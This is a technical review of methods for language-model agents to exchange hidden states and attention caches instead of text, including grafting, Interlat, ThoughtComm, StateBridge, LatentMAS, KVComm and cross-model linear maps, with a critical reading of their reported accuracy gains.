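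Written probabilities may still leave out something useful when the receiver has to revise an answer given new evidence. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LProp* with a sender that had private evidence and a receiver that saw only later, public evidence. The sender passed on a list of candidate answers, each with a probability and a vector derived from its hidden states. With Qwen3-8B, the receiver corrected more of the sender's mistakes on all four benchmarks with this list than with probabilities alone or a 128-token text summary. For this benefit, developers have to fit the components that write and read the vectors separately for each model.

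## Sending hidden states

Hidden states can preserve information that text leaves out, such as near-ties between alternatives and partly formed conclusions, but the receiving model may not be able to interpret these states. It was trained to process only token embeddings at its input and its own hidden states in later layers.

To send a hidden state, Ramesh and Li overwrite a single vector at an intermediate layer of the receiver, in a step they call grafting. Interlat, from Du, Wang and colleagues, sends one vector for every token of the sender's message and trains the receiver to read them. ThoughtComm, from *Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), tries to separate what the agents have in common from what only one of them holds. StateBridge, from Peng and colleagues, rotates hidden states so that they resemble token embeddings.

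| Design | Vectors per message | Where they enter | Parts that need training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grafting | 1 | Layer 26, last position | None |
| Interlat | About 440, or 8 to 128 after compression | Input | Receiver and adapter, plus the sender for compression |
| ThoughtComm | Usually 1 | Input | Autoencoder and adapter |
| StateBridge | 64 | Input | None |

### Overwriting one vector

In the landmark game, which Ramesh and Li call Countries, the system replaces the receiver's hidden state b after layer 26, at the last token of the prompt. The replacement is a + b, (a + b)/2 or a, where a is the sender's hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so only the last six process the new vector. Those layers also store keys and values computed from it, which later tokens of the answer can attend to.

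Ramesh and Li also tested a second game, Tip Sheets, in which the sender has news about three companies and the receiver has to choose one to invest in. With two copies of Llama-3.2-3B, the receiver was right this often:

| Message | Countries | Tip Sheets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 39% |
| Text | 69% | 74% |
| Sum | 34% | 50% |
| Mean | 36% | 80% |
| Replacement | 78% | 90% |
| One model with both prompts | 84% | 100% |

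Replacement works surprisingly well, even though it deletes part of the receiver's computation. Ramesh and Li suggest that the receiver's states at earlier positions still hold most of what it needs from its prompt. They also suggest that a sum does worse because it has about twice the norm of a normal hidden state, which makes it unlike any input the later layers received in training.

The lead over text is less certain than the paper implies. Countries has 100 questions, so the gap between 78% and 69% is nine questions. The paper gives confidence intervals less than a point wide, but the sampling error on 100 questions is eight or nine points either way. Ramesh and Li also chose layer 26 after trying all 900 pairs of layers from 1 to 30 on these same two games, which favors grafting. Still, replacement beat text in both games and at both model sizes, so the advantage is probably real.

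The reasoning tests are harder to interpret. In these tests, the 3B model sent a vector to the 8B model, and both had read the same question. On samples of 100 items, grafting beat a two-round text debate on five of seven tests and tied on professional law. It lost on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where it scored 64% and the debate scored 75%. The paper's headline gain of "up to 27.0%" is a relative increase on formal logic, where accuracy rose from 37% to 47%.

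Across all 57 subjects of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, grafting averaged 62.7% and debate 60.7%. Grafting beat debate in 35 subjects, tied in 13 and lost in 9. Some of its worst losses were in subjects that need calculation. It scored 28% in both college physics and abstract algebra, where debate scored 50%, and 58% in elementary mathematics, where debate scored 75%.

To test communication between identical 8B models, Ramesh and Li had the sender write a full answer, then inserted the hidden state from the end of that answer into the receiver. The receiver scored 60% on GSM8K, the same as it scored alone, while a text debate reached 70%. One explanation is that a debater's text includes its working, which a single vector may not convey. However, one vector can sometimes be enough for these problems. When the 3B model sent its vector through a linear map trained on GSM8K's training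 problems, the 8B receiver scored 78%.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement over a single model comes from the message. The 3B model alone scored 0% on professional law and 11% on college biology, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that many of its answers were marked wrong because of their format. In the paper's sample outputs, the receiver often answers in numbered steps after grafting, which the 8B model alone mostly doesn't do, so grafting might help partly by changing how the receiver writes. Grafting a vector from an unrelated question would test this, because a message can change a receiver's behavior without the receiver using the information in it, as *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) points out.

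### Training the receiver to read a sequence

Interlat sends far more, with one hidden state for each token of a plan the sender writes. The system saves the final-layer state from which the model chose each token. A small adapter, made up of an attention layer and a projection, rescales these vectors and converts them into a form the receiver can use. The receiver's input then consists of its prompt, a start marker, the converted vectors and an end marker. Interlat's main test is ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an object and putting it somewhere.

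Du, Wang and colleagues train the adapter and the receiver together, with the loss

L = L_task + λ_S L_sep + λ_A L_align

L_task rewards correct actions. The separation loss is there because a receiver can learn to ignore the message and rely on its prompt:

L_sep = −average over t of JS(p(· | H), p(· | H̃))

Here H is the correct message, H̃ is a message from another task, and p is the receiver's distribution over its next token at position t. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The receiver can therefore lower its loss by responding differently to the two messages. It could also do this by producing strange tokens, so the alignment loss keeps its predictions close to those of a model that reads the plan P as text:

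L_align = average over t of [β KL(p(· | H) ‖ p_plan(· | P)) + α (1 − cos(z(H), z_plan(P)))]

KL is another measure of the difference between distributions, and z is the vector of token scores before softmax. Learning to read hidden states from scratch was unstable early in development, so during training the system replaces a random-length prefix of each message with ordinary token embeddings from the plan.

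With Qwen2.5-7B models, the success rates on ALFWorld were:

| Receiver and message | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Interlat, hidden states | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| Interlat, same plan as text | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| Interlat, no message | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Interlat, hidden states from another task | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| Interlat, random vectors with matching mean and covariance | 65.7% | 64.9% |
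| Separate model trained with written plans | 67.1% | 64.9% |
| Separate model trained without plans | 65.7% | 62.7% |

The six-point lead over text on seen tasks overstates the benefit of hidden states. The Interlat receiver did worse with a written plan than a separate model did with no plan, so it uses text poorly. The model trained to use written plans is a better comparison, and the lead over it is 3.4 points on seen tasks and 0.5 on unseen ones.

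The control results are also mixed. Hidden states from another task helped no more than silence, which shows that the receiver distinguishes between messages. But the separation loss trains it to do this, which could lower its score on mismatched messages even if it took little useful information from the correct ones. The random vectors raise more doubt, because they contain no plan but scored within half a point of the real message on unseen tasks. On seen tasks the real message scored 4.8 points higher, so its content probably mattered there.

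On MATH, a set of competition problems, Interlat scored 36.9%. A model trained with written reasoning scored 38.4%, and one trained without it scored 36.3%. Interlat led on the hardest problems, by 15.8% to 15.1%. Du, Wang and colleagues attribute this lead to hidden states keeping several lines of reasoning open, but a gap of less than one point is weak support.

The full messages are long, so Du, Wang and colleagues also trained a sender to write shorter ones. The sender runs a fixed number of latent steps and sends the resulting vectors. The receiver stays frozen during training. One loss rewards correct actions. Another compares the receiver's predictions under the short and full messages, with more weight where the full message had reduced the receiver's uncertainty. A third keeps the average directions of the two messages similar.

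With eight vectors, the receiver completed 66.4% of seen tasks, keeping about half of the full message's advantage over no message. On unseen tasks it completed 60.5%, slightly fewer than with no message. With 128 vectors, it completed 68.1% of seen tasks and 62.9% of unseen tasks. Small differences here mean little, because simply cutting the original sequence gave erratic results. The receiver completed 72.1% of seen tasks with half of the vectors but 66.4% with 60% of them.

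### Separating shared and private factors

ThoughtComm starts from a model of where hidden states come from. Suppose two agents discuss how to get to an airport. One chooses a car because of its luggage and the need for speed, and the other chooses a train because it is fast and punctual. Speed is then a shared factor, while luggage and punctuality are private ones. Zheng and colleagues write this as

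H = f(Z)

where H contains the hidden states of all the agents, Z contains the factors, and f is an unknown function. A factor belongs to an agent if changing it would change that agent's hidden state. The Jacobian of f, its table of partial derivatives, contains this information, because an entry that is zero everywhere means that the factor has no effect on that number.

The theorems show that, under certain conditions, someone who sees only H can tell shared factors from private ones and work out which agents each factor affects. The function f must be twice differentiable and invertible, so that the hidden states fully determine the factors. The Jacobian must vary enough across situations to reveal every dependence that its pattern of zeros allows, and a further technical condition links the true and estimated patterns. The estimated model must reproduce the distribution of hidden states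 exactly, with as few nonzero entries in its Jacobian as possible.

Even then, the theorems don't isolate every factor. They rule out a mixture of speed with luggage, but if cost were also a shared factor, speed and cost could still be mixed together. They also don't show that language models produce hidden states in this way. Zheng and colleagues recovered the factors from artificial data that they generated by applying an invertible function to known factors. For language models, they use an approximation, training an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) on the agents' hidden states with a penalty that favors small entries in the Jacobian. The autoencoder learns from 500 problems, whereas an exact match would require unlimited data.

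After each round of debate, the autoencoder extracts the factors from the hidden state at each agent's last token. The system selects the factors for each agent and weights them by how many agents share them. It then converts them into a prefix, usually one vector, and places it before the agent's next prompt. The agents also still exchange written messages.

The selection step gives each agent only the factors that already affect its own hidden state. The agent that chose the car would get luggage and speed, with speed weighted differently because the other agent shares it, but never punctuality. As described, the prefix therefore can't deliver a fact that only the sender knows, though an agent can learn from it which of its own considerations others share.

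In debates between three copies of Qwen3-1.7B, ThoughtComm scored 93.0% on medium-difficulty MATH problems, compared with 75.8% for a method that trains the debaters themselves and 43.6% for a single answer. On GSM8K, ThoughtComm's lead over the trained debaters was smaller, at 85.0% to 84.2% with the same model. With Llama-3-8B, ThoughtComm scored slightly lower than the trained debaters, at 68.4% to 69.2%.

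These comparisons don't isolate the prefix's effect, because they don't include the same debate without one. The adapter's training also rewards fluent text that resembles what the model would have written without the prefix, rather than useful content. Lengthening the prefix from 1 vector to 16 changed accuracy by less than 5%, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign of efficiency. We'd also expect this result if the prefix mostly influenced the model in a general way rather than conveying specific information.

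### Rotating hidden states into embeddings

StateBridge needs no training. The sender writes its message as usual, and the system keeps the final-layer hidden states and the embeddings of the last 64 tokens. It then searches for a rotation that turns one set of vectors into the other. Peng and colleagues prefer a rotation because it preserves distances and angles, which they take to encode similarity in meaning.

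The system first subtracts the means μ_S and μ_R, and then whitens both sets, which means rescaling them so that no direction varies more than another:

S_w = (S − μ_S) Σ_S^(−1/2)

R_w = (R − μ_R) Σ_R^(−1/2)

The matrices Σ_S and Σ_R are the covariances of the two sets, plus a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The best rotation comes from a standard matrix factorization, S_wᵀR_w = UDVᵀ, which gives Q = UVᵀ. The last step restores the scale and position of the embeddings:

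S̃ = S_w Q Σ_R^(1/2) + μ_R

The system scales each vector to the average norm of a token embedding, since final hidden states in Qwen3-4B have norms about 140 times larger. It then moves each vector 30% of the way toward the nearest token embedding and places all 64 vectors before the receiver's prompt.

Peng and colleagues tested this on a chain of four agents that all saw the question. StateBridge had the best or joint-best score in 22 of 26 combinations of model and task. Its average was higher than that of text with all four models:

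| Model | Text | StateBridge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.9% | 82.4% |
| OLMo3-7B | 73.9% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.2% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.1% | 81.0% |

Qwen3-8B's largest gain from using StateBridge instead of text was on a set of 30 competition math problems, where its score rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems. On 198 graduate-level science questions, its score rose from 43.4% to 52.5%. On GSM8K, the two larger Qwen models did slightly worse with StateBridge than with text.

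The equations have a consequence that undercuts the explanation for these gains. Whitening three points turns them into an equilateral triangle, whatever triangle they formed before. In the same way, whitening 64 vectors in the 2,560 dimensions of Qwen3-4B leaves every pair the same distance apart. This erases the distances that the rotation was supposed to preserve. It also gives the hidden states and the embeddings the same shape, so a rotation can place one set exactly on top of the other, apart from the effect of the small constant. S_w Q is then equal to R_w, and the last step gives

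S̃ = R_w Σ_R^(1/2) + μ_R = R

The receiver would get the embeddings of the last 64 tokens, just as if it had read them as text. The hidden states would not affect the message, which could carry at most about 1,100 bits, like any other 64 tokens.

One of the paper's experiments doesn't fit this conclusion. Peng and colleagues replaced the rotation with ridge regression, a less constrained linear fit, and proved that with little regularization it also returns the token embeddings. The two versions should then have performed alike, but ridge regression averaged 74.9% and the rotation 82.4%. The gap may exist because the code differs from the equations. According to the paper, the system computes the whitening once per batch, and if a batch contained more vectors than dimensions, a perfect match would generally be impossible.

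The other checks are inconclusive. Replacing the prefix with random noise lowered the average to 48.8%, well below the 71.6% of a single agent, so noise disrupts the receiver. In a medical example, a critic restated the planner's plan from the prefix and used the term "koilonychia" for the patient's abnormal nails, though the term didn't appear among the last 16 tokens. But the critic's standard prompt includes the question, so the model could have supplied the term itself. A more direct test would send the same 64 tokens as plain text.

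### One vector or many, with or without training

Sending more vectors helps only if the receiver can handle them. When Ramesh and Li added the sender's states at every position instead of just the last, accuracy fell on five of seven tests, including a drop from 65% to 35% on high school psychology. A whole sequence of unfamiliar vectors can disrupt all of the receiver's computation, where a single one would disrupt only part of it.

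Converted hidden states can closely match the receiver's own and still reduce its accuracy. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) trained a linear map from a model with 160 million parameters to one with 410 million. The converted states pointed in almost the same direction as the receiver's own, with an average cosine similarity of 0.97. Yet when they replaced the receiver's states across the prompt in one layer, its accuracy fell from 8.8% to 0.3%, and correcting the vectors' length raised it only to 0.8%. Putting the receiver's own states back through the same software changed nothing, so the map's small remaining errors probably caused the drop. Adding a small amount of the converted states did no harm but gave no clear benefit. The receiver already had the full question and context, so the sender's states could add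 little.

Training can enable a receiver to read long messages. Interlat's success rate on seen tasks fell from 70.5% to 4.1% without its adapter, and to 33.1% without the gradual introduction of hidden states. However, each receiver needs its own training, which can also improve its performance on the task or make it worse at reading text, so the results are harder to interpret. Grafting avoids that problem, and its clearest success is on a task where the receiver needs a single fact from an identical model.

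In *KVComm*, Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states are a poor medium for untrained receivers in general. They removed hidden states at individual positions in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the last position matters most in the later layers, which is where grafting overwrites it. Adding the sender's states as extra positions does not overwrite the receiver's last state. On questions that require combining several documents, this worked when the states were taken from early layers and inserted into early layers, but the receiver then had to do most of the processing itself. Performance dropped sharply when the states were inserted into later layers.

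This is partly because a hidden state belongs to one layer. Liu notes that a hidden state lacks the keys a model needs to attend back to earlier tokens. An attention cache supplies keys and values for every layer, and the receiver can attend to them without overwriting any of its own states.

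## Sending attention caches between copies of one model

When a system sends a single hidden state, that one vector must contain everything the receiver might need. With an attention cache, the receiver can select information from the sender's context as it generates. Suppose only the planner has read the juice-carton question, and the solver has received the planner's cache. When the solver needs the volume of the larger carton, it compares its query with the stored key at every position in the planner's prompt and gives most of the weight to the position of "64 ounces". A few tokens later, it can look up the price in the same way.

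For each position, Qwen3-8B stores 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 = 73,728 numbers in its attention cache, 18 times as many as in one hidden state. Like hidden states, these numbers add no information to the prompt's tokens, but they are already in the form the receiver's attention uses, so a copy of the model can read them without training.

### LatentMAS, step by step

LatentMAS, the system from Zou and colleagues, uses the cache to pass on both the sender's prompt and reasoning that the sender did without writing. In the chain of planner, critic, refiner and solver, a hand-off works like this:

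1. The planner reads its prompt of t tokens in one prefill pass. This fills its cache and produces a final hidden state h at the last position.
2. Instead of choosing a token, the system multiplies h by a matrix W_a and feeds the result back as the next input. This latent step adds one position to the cache at every layer and produces a new h. The planner takes m such steps, with m between 0 and 80.
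3. The system copies the keys and values of all t + m positions at every layer.
4. It places them in front of the critic's own keys and values, layer by layer. The critic then reads its prompt, runs its own latent steps and passes on the enlarged cache.

Only the solver writes text.

The matrix W_a is needed because a model uses two tables with one row per token. W_in contains the embeddings that the first layer receives. W_out contains the vectors that the model compares with its final hidden state to score each possible next token. If h closely matches a token's row in W_out, the next input should resemble the same token's row in W_in. Zou and colleagues therefore look for the matrix that minimizes

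‖β W_out W_a − W_in‖²

where β corrects for the difference in scale between hidden states and embeddings. This is a least-squares problem, with the solution

W_a = (1/β) (W_outᵀ W_out + λI)⁻¹ W_outᵀ W_in

The small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. For Qwen3-8B the matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, and the system computes it once, without training.

The justification for this formula assumes that each hidden state is a weighted mixture of rows of W_out, and that the same mixture of rows of W_in would be a suitable input. A latent step then resembles a step of CIPHER, which also feeds back a mixture of embeddings. Some models, including Qwen3-4B, use the same table for W_in and W_out. For these models, the formula does little more than divide h by β, which changes the vector's length but hardly its direction.

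On three benchmarks, applying the matrix raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 points. Accuracy generally rose with the number of latent steps until around 40 to 80 steps, then leveled off or fell.

### What the equivalence theorem proves

The paper's claim that passing a cache loses nothing is Theorem 3.3, under which an agent produces the same output whether it takes over its predecessor's cache or receives the predecessor's outputs directly as input. The proof goes layer by layer. The first layer's inputs are the same by assumption, and a layer with the same inputs passes the same output to the next, so the final hidden states are the same.

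This is correct for a receiver that would otherwise have read the sender's entire sequence, including the sender's instructions, at the start of its own input. An ordinary text agent reads only what its predecessor wrote. If the agent's own instructions come before that text, its hidden states for the text also reflect those instructions.

The theorem also gives no reason to expect better answers. If the sender reasoned in words, the theorem implies that passing the cache has the same effect as passing the full sequence as text, but takes less time. If the sender used latent steps, its "outputs" are vectors, and the theorem compares passing their cache with feeding the same vectors in again. The comparison with a good text message rests instead on Theorem 3.1, the counting argument with three values per dimension.

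One of the paper's experiments separates how agents reason from how they communicate. The first row below comes from the paper's main results, and the others from this experiment. All rows use Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, short programming tasks (MBPP+) and medical exam questions (MedQA).

| Reasoning and message | GSM8K | MBPP+ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reasoning, text message | 92.3% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
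| Text reasoning, cache | 90.1% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Latent steps, text message | 85.5% | 66.4% | 65.9% |
| Latent steps, cache | 93.8% | 74.6% | 75.3% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning and cache passing both contribute to the gains, but they leave the first row out of their comparison. Including it shows that when the agents reasoned in text, replacing text messages with caches lowered accuracy on all three tests. The third row also uses a weak text channel, since each agent passed on only the last 128 tokens it decoded.

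### Accuracy against text agents

Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS beats text agents by an average of 2.8% in the chain and 4.6% in the group of specialists. For the chain of Qwen3 models, individual results range from 1.6 points below text to 5.4 points above.

These averages are hard to reproduce from the paper's results. The 24 differences for Qwen3 models in the chain average 1.5 points, or about 2.3% as relative increases, and the 24 for the specialist group average 0.8 points, or about 1.3%. In the chain, the average gain is largest on MBPP+, at 3.9 points, and smallest on GSM8K, at 0.4. On each of the two sets of 30 competition math problems, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points.

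The paper's abstract reports "up to 14.6% higher accuracy", but this is the chain's average improvement over *one model working alone*. Across the same 24 results, text agents beat the single model by an average of 6.2 points and LatentMAS beat it by 7.7, so an ordinary text team achieved about four-fifths of the gain without latent communication.

The paper's claims about speed and token use are stronger than its accuracy results, which have not held up well. LatentMAS scored below text agents in 18 of 21 comparisons in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). *LatentLens* (2026) reports that LatentMAS agents generally did better without the latent input.

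### Sending only some of the layers

In KVComm, from Shi and colleagues, the sender is given some documents and the receiver is given only a question about them. The sender runs a single prefill pass and generates no text. The system sends the keys and values from selected layers, and the receiver attends to them alongside its own. At the other layers, the receiver attends only to its own positions. The two models can be copies or differently fine-tuned versions of one base model.

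To choose the layers, the system first measures how much attention the question's tokens pay to the documents' tokens in each layer, averaged over all heads. It rescales these averages so that they run from 0 to 1, which gives a score A(l) for layer l. It then combines this score with a bell curve centered on a chosen layer μ:

score(l) = α A(l) + (1 − α) exp(−(l − μ)² / 2σ²)

The weight α balances the two terms, and σ sets the width of the curve. The system sends the layers with the highest scores. The curve favors middle layers because Shi and colleagues expect them to hold the most transferable meaning, early layers to capture surface patterns, and late layers to specialize in the prediction. One example is enough for calibration, and the system then uses the same layers for the whole dataset.

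According to the abstract, KVComm can send "as few as 30%" of the layers and still perform comparably to a single model that reads everything. The averages below cover eight tests, scored from 0 to 1 by overlap with the correct answer. Each pair consists of two fine-tuned versions of the same model.

| What the receiver gets | Llama pair | Qwen pair | Falcon pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
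| Text debate with the sender | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cache, 30% of layers | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Cache, 50% of layers | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| Cache, 70% of layers | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Documents as text | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

On these averages, 30% of the layers is not enough. The Qwen receiver did worse with 30% of the layers than with no message on six of the eight tests. With 70% of the layers, the Llama and Qwen pairs came close to the results for reading the documents.

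The choice of layers makes a large difference. With the Llama pair, sending a random half of the layers gave an average score of 0.24, compared with 0.47 for the half that KVComm selected. When 70% of the layers were sent, the gap narrowed to 0.44 for random layers and 0.48 for KVComm's, since two selections that large share most of their layers.

KVComm beats text debate, but this doesn't show that it beats text in general. In the debate, the sender has to write about long documents without knowing the question, so it often leaves out what the receiver needs. On questions about single long documents, the Falcon pair scored 0.11 with debate and 0.45 with half of the cache. But the sender could instead forward the documents as text, as in the last row, and this gave the best average for every pair. KVComm did beat forwarding on some individual tests. On questions about research papers, the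 Qwen receiver scored 0.21 with 70% of the layers and 0.10 with the documents as text. Shi and colleagues suggest that receiving fewer layers may help the receiver focus. Overall, though, the reason to send the cache here is to save the receiver from processing the documents itself.

Shi and colleagues also tested grafting, Ramesh and Li's method of replacing one hidden state. It scored zero on the landmark game with all three pairs, whereas Ramesh and Li reported 78% with two copies of Llama-3.2-3B. Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss of the receiver's own last state, but Ramesh and Li overwrote that state too, so its loss doesn't explain the difference.

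Attention may also be a poor guide to which layers matter. In KITE, Zhang and colleagues test each layer directly. They record the receiver's final hidden states while it writes an answer with the full cache. They then give it one layer's cache at a time, make it follow the same answer word for word, and measure how far its hidden states drift. The agents send only the cache of the layer that causes the least drift. For ten randomly chosen layers in each of three models, the average correlation between drift and accuracy was between −0.65 and −0.86. KVComm's attention scores correlated much more weakly with accuracy, between 0.08 and 0.45.

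In the four-agent chain, sending this one layer gave higher accuracy than sending all of them in all 21 comparisons. This is surprising because the test selects the layer that best imitates the full cache. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the other layers add redundant or conflicting information. But every agent in these tests had the question, so a smaller message may have interfered less with a solver that could answer without one.

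### Building blocks that share caches

*Agent Primitives* builds teams from three types of blocks whose members communicate through caches. In a review block, a solver and a critic take turns improving an answer. In a voting block, several solvers work separately and a selector combines their caches. In a planning block, a planner's cache guides one or more executors. Another language model, GPT-5.2 by default, picks and combines blocks for each question, using a library of 45 earlier team designs.

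With Qwen3-8B, these teams averaged 75.3% over eight benchmarks, compared with 58.8% for a single model, 66.1% for text agents and 67.8% for LatentMAS. On the seven benchmarks that both papers use, the figures for the single model, text agents and LatentMAS exactly match those of Zou and colleagues, so they probably aren't an independent check. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, LatentMAS averaged 10.1 points below a single model.

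Much of the lead comes from choosing a team design to suit each question. When the system picked a design at random, accuracy on the 2025 competition math problems fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. A better test of the channel changed only how the members of each block communicated. On the same 30 problems, switching from text to caches raised accuracy from 50.0% to 60.0% for the review block, from 56.7% to 66.7% for the voting block and from 53.3% to 66.7% for the planning block, a gain of three or four problems in each case.

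Another experiment gave a model part of a correct solution to a school math problem and asked it to finish. When the partial solution contained ten irrelevant sentences, the model succeeded 47% of the time if it received the solution as text and 93% if it received the cache.

These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's assumption that generating from a cache is roughly equivalent to generating from the tokens behind it. If that assumption holds, two channels carrying the same tokens should produce similar scores. Large gaps suggest that something else differed between the conditions. For example, the text agents may have passed on less of their work, or the receiver may have treated a cache as its own reasoning and text as a message from someone else.

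### Correcting the positions

*Agent Primitives* places the receiver's instructions first and the sender's cache after them, which creates a problem with positions. Most current models mark position with rotary encoding (RoPE), which splits each key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. It rotates queries the same way, so the match between a query and a key depends on the distance between them.

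The cache stores the keys after this rotation. Suppose the solver's instructions take up 50 positions, and the word "ounce" was at position 20 in the planner's sequence. In the joined cache it should be at position 70, but its key still has the rotation for position 20. To the solver's attention, the word appears to be in the middle of the solver's own instructions. The correction undoes the old rotation and applies the new one:

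R(70) R(20)⁻¹ k = R(50) k

where R(t) is the rotation for position t and k is the stored key. Every key from the planner therefore needs the same extra rotation, by 50 positions. Values have no rotation, so the system can copy them unchanged. *KVLink* (2025), a method for reusing the caches of separate documents, avoids the problem by storing keys without their rotation and applying it once the final order is known. LatentMAS's chain doesn't need a correction, because the sender's cache comes first and the receiver's numbering continues from its end.

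Skipping the correction can lower scores sharply. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the full *Agent Primitives* system fell from 85.3% to 31.1% on a programming benchmark and from 81.9% to 36.6% on medical questions. With Qwen3-8B, it lost only 1.2 and 2.7 points on the same tests, though it lost 13.3 points on competition math. It isn't clear why skipping the correction hurts the Llama model much more.

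### Joining caches from two senders

Even with correct positions, a joined cache differs from one a model computes by reading everything in sequence. Each sender computes its keys and values without access to the other's material, so they can't reflect it. The system also has to decide which cache comes first.

Baquero and Brito (2026), in *Cache Merging as a Convergent Replicated State for Multi-Agent Latent Reasoning*, measured the effect of this choice using 100 problems, each split between two agents. One agent might read "Alice is 3× as old as Bob" and the other "Together they are 40". Each ran 20 or 40 latent steps, and a third agent answered from their joined caches. All three were copies of Qwen3-1.7B. An agent with only one half of each problem scored 5% or 2%, so a correct answer nearly always required both halves.

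| Order of the caches | Senders know the question, 20 steps | Senders know the question, 40 steps | Senders don't know it, 20 steps | Senders don't know it, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half, then second | 89% | 85% | 90% | 85% |
| Second half, then first | 90% | 91% | 83% | 77% |
| Larger average key first | 93% | 94% | 86% | 85% |

The caches transmitted facts, since no agent could have reached these scores from one half alone. Which order worked better depended on whether the senders knew the question. With Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of order changed the score by 19 points.

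Baquero and Brito's solution, in the last row, sorts the caches by the average length of their key vectors at one middle layer, so the order doesn't depend on which cache arrives first. They argue that longer keys indicate denser information, which should go first because keys at the front keep their original rotation. The evidence for that explanation is thin. The accuracy differences between sorting and the better fixed order are not statistically significant, but sorting has the practical benefit of removing the need to guess the order.

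On these problems, a single copy of the model that read both halves as text answered all 100 correctly, while the best joined cache reached 94%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different documents, joining caches with this sorting method scored 7 points lower than sending the text. On a similar dataset, MuSiQue, the two did equally well. Baquero and Brito found that with more than two senders, joining caches gave the receiver all the material but didn't by itself combine it into an answer.

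## Sending internal states between different models

Text works between any two language models, because each can split a string of characters into its own tokens. Internal states can be used only by the model that produced them. Suppose the planner is still Qwen3-8B but the solver is now Llama-3.1-8B. The solver can read the planner's message about juice cartons as easily as before, but it couldn't use the planner's attention cache if the system copied it over.

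### How two models can differ

The most obvious difference between models is the length of their hidden states. A hidden state has 2,560 numbers in Qwen3-4B and 4,096 in Qwen3-8B, so a system can't add one to the other. A matrix of the right shape can convert between the two lengths, if someone finds suitable entries for it. Ramesh and Li's linear map is one such matrix.

Models also differ in depth. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32, with no obvious way to pair them up. In Cache-to-Cache, Fu and colleagues count back from the end, so Llama's last layer pairs with Qwen's last and its first with Qwen's fifth. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) match layers by relative depth, pairing the receiver's layer l with the sender's layer l × L_S / L_R, rounded, where L_S and L_R are the sender's and receiver's layer counts. If Qwen were sending to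 Llama, Llama's layer 16 would get Qwen's layer 18.

The number of key-value heads in each layer can also differ between models. These two models both have 8 heads of 128 numbers each. Chen and colleagues reuse some of the sender's heads if the receiver has more heads than the sender, and leave some out if it has fewer.

Different tokenizers split the same text in different places, so the two caches can have different lengths. Fu and colleagues convert each of the receiver's tokens back into characters and run those through the sender's tokenizer. If this gives several tokens, they use the one that covers the most characters.

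Position encoding is easier to handle, because a system can undo the sender's rotation of each key, convert the key, and then apply the receiver's rotation. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, found that skipping the last step reduced accuracy on MMLU from 78.1% to 25.8%, about the level of guessing.

Two models can match in all of these respects and still be incompatible, because training doesn't determine which direction in a vector represents a given concept, such as a price. In *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026) trained two small models that differed only in their random starting weights. When one model continued a text from the other's unconverted cache, its average loss per token rose from 3.09 to 4.94, equivalent to choosing among 140 equally likely next tokens instead of 22.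 A linear map brought the loss back to 3.09, so the two models had apparently learned much the same features in different directions.

### Linear maps within a model family

Heo and colleagues, at the chip company NVIDIA, tested how far linear maps can go with larger models. The receiver never reads the prompt and instead continues from a converted cache. For each key-value head in each of the receiver's layers, they predict the keys as

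k̂ = xW + b

where x joins the keys from the sender layers that best predict that layer, and W and b come from ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a small penalty on large entries. Values get a separate map. Fitting takes 47 to 87 minutes on eight processors with 500 web texts and needs no gradient training, though the resulting maps contain 1.0 to 3.4 billion numbers per pair of models.

The table below gives the percentage of the receiver's normal accuracy that remained when it used the converted cache.

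| Sender and receiver | Average of five tests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B to 32B | 97.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | 87.5% | 68.8% |
| Ministral 3, 3B to 8B | 76.2% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 72.8% | 18.2% |
| Ministral 3, 3B to 14B | 44.2% | 3.2% |
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 41.6% | 1.6% |

The paper counts the first four pairs as successes, but their average scores overstate how well they did, because four of the five tests are multiple choice and guessing alone would produce a good part of the normal score. On GSM8K, which requires worked answers, only the first pair came close to the normal score.

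A close numerical fit doesn't guarantee a usable cache. For both the Llama pair and the smallest Ministral pair, the linear map explained 84% of the variance in the keys from the calibration texts. But when the larger model sent its cache to the smaller one, the Ministral receiver kept 93% of its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, while the Llama receiver kept only 37%. Heo and colleagues found that errors matter most in the directions that attention relies on. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network moved errors away from those directions and raised the worst pair's HellaSwag figure from 59% to 96%. Errors in those directions may also explain why Zhang and Xin's converted vectors did so much damage despite being almost identical to the receiver's own.

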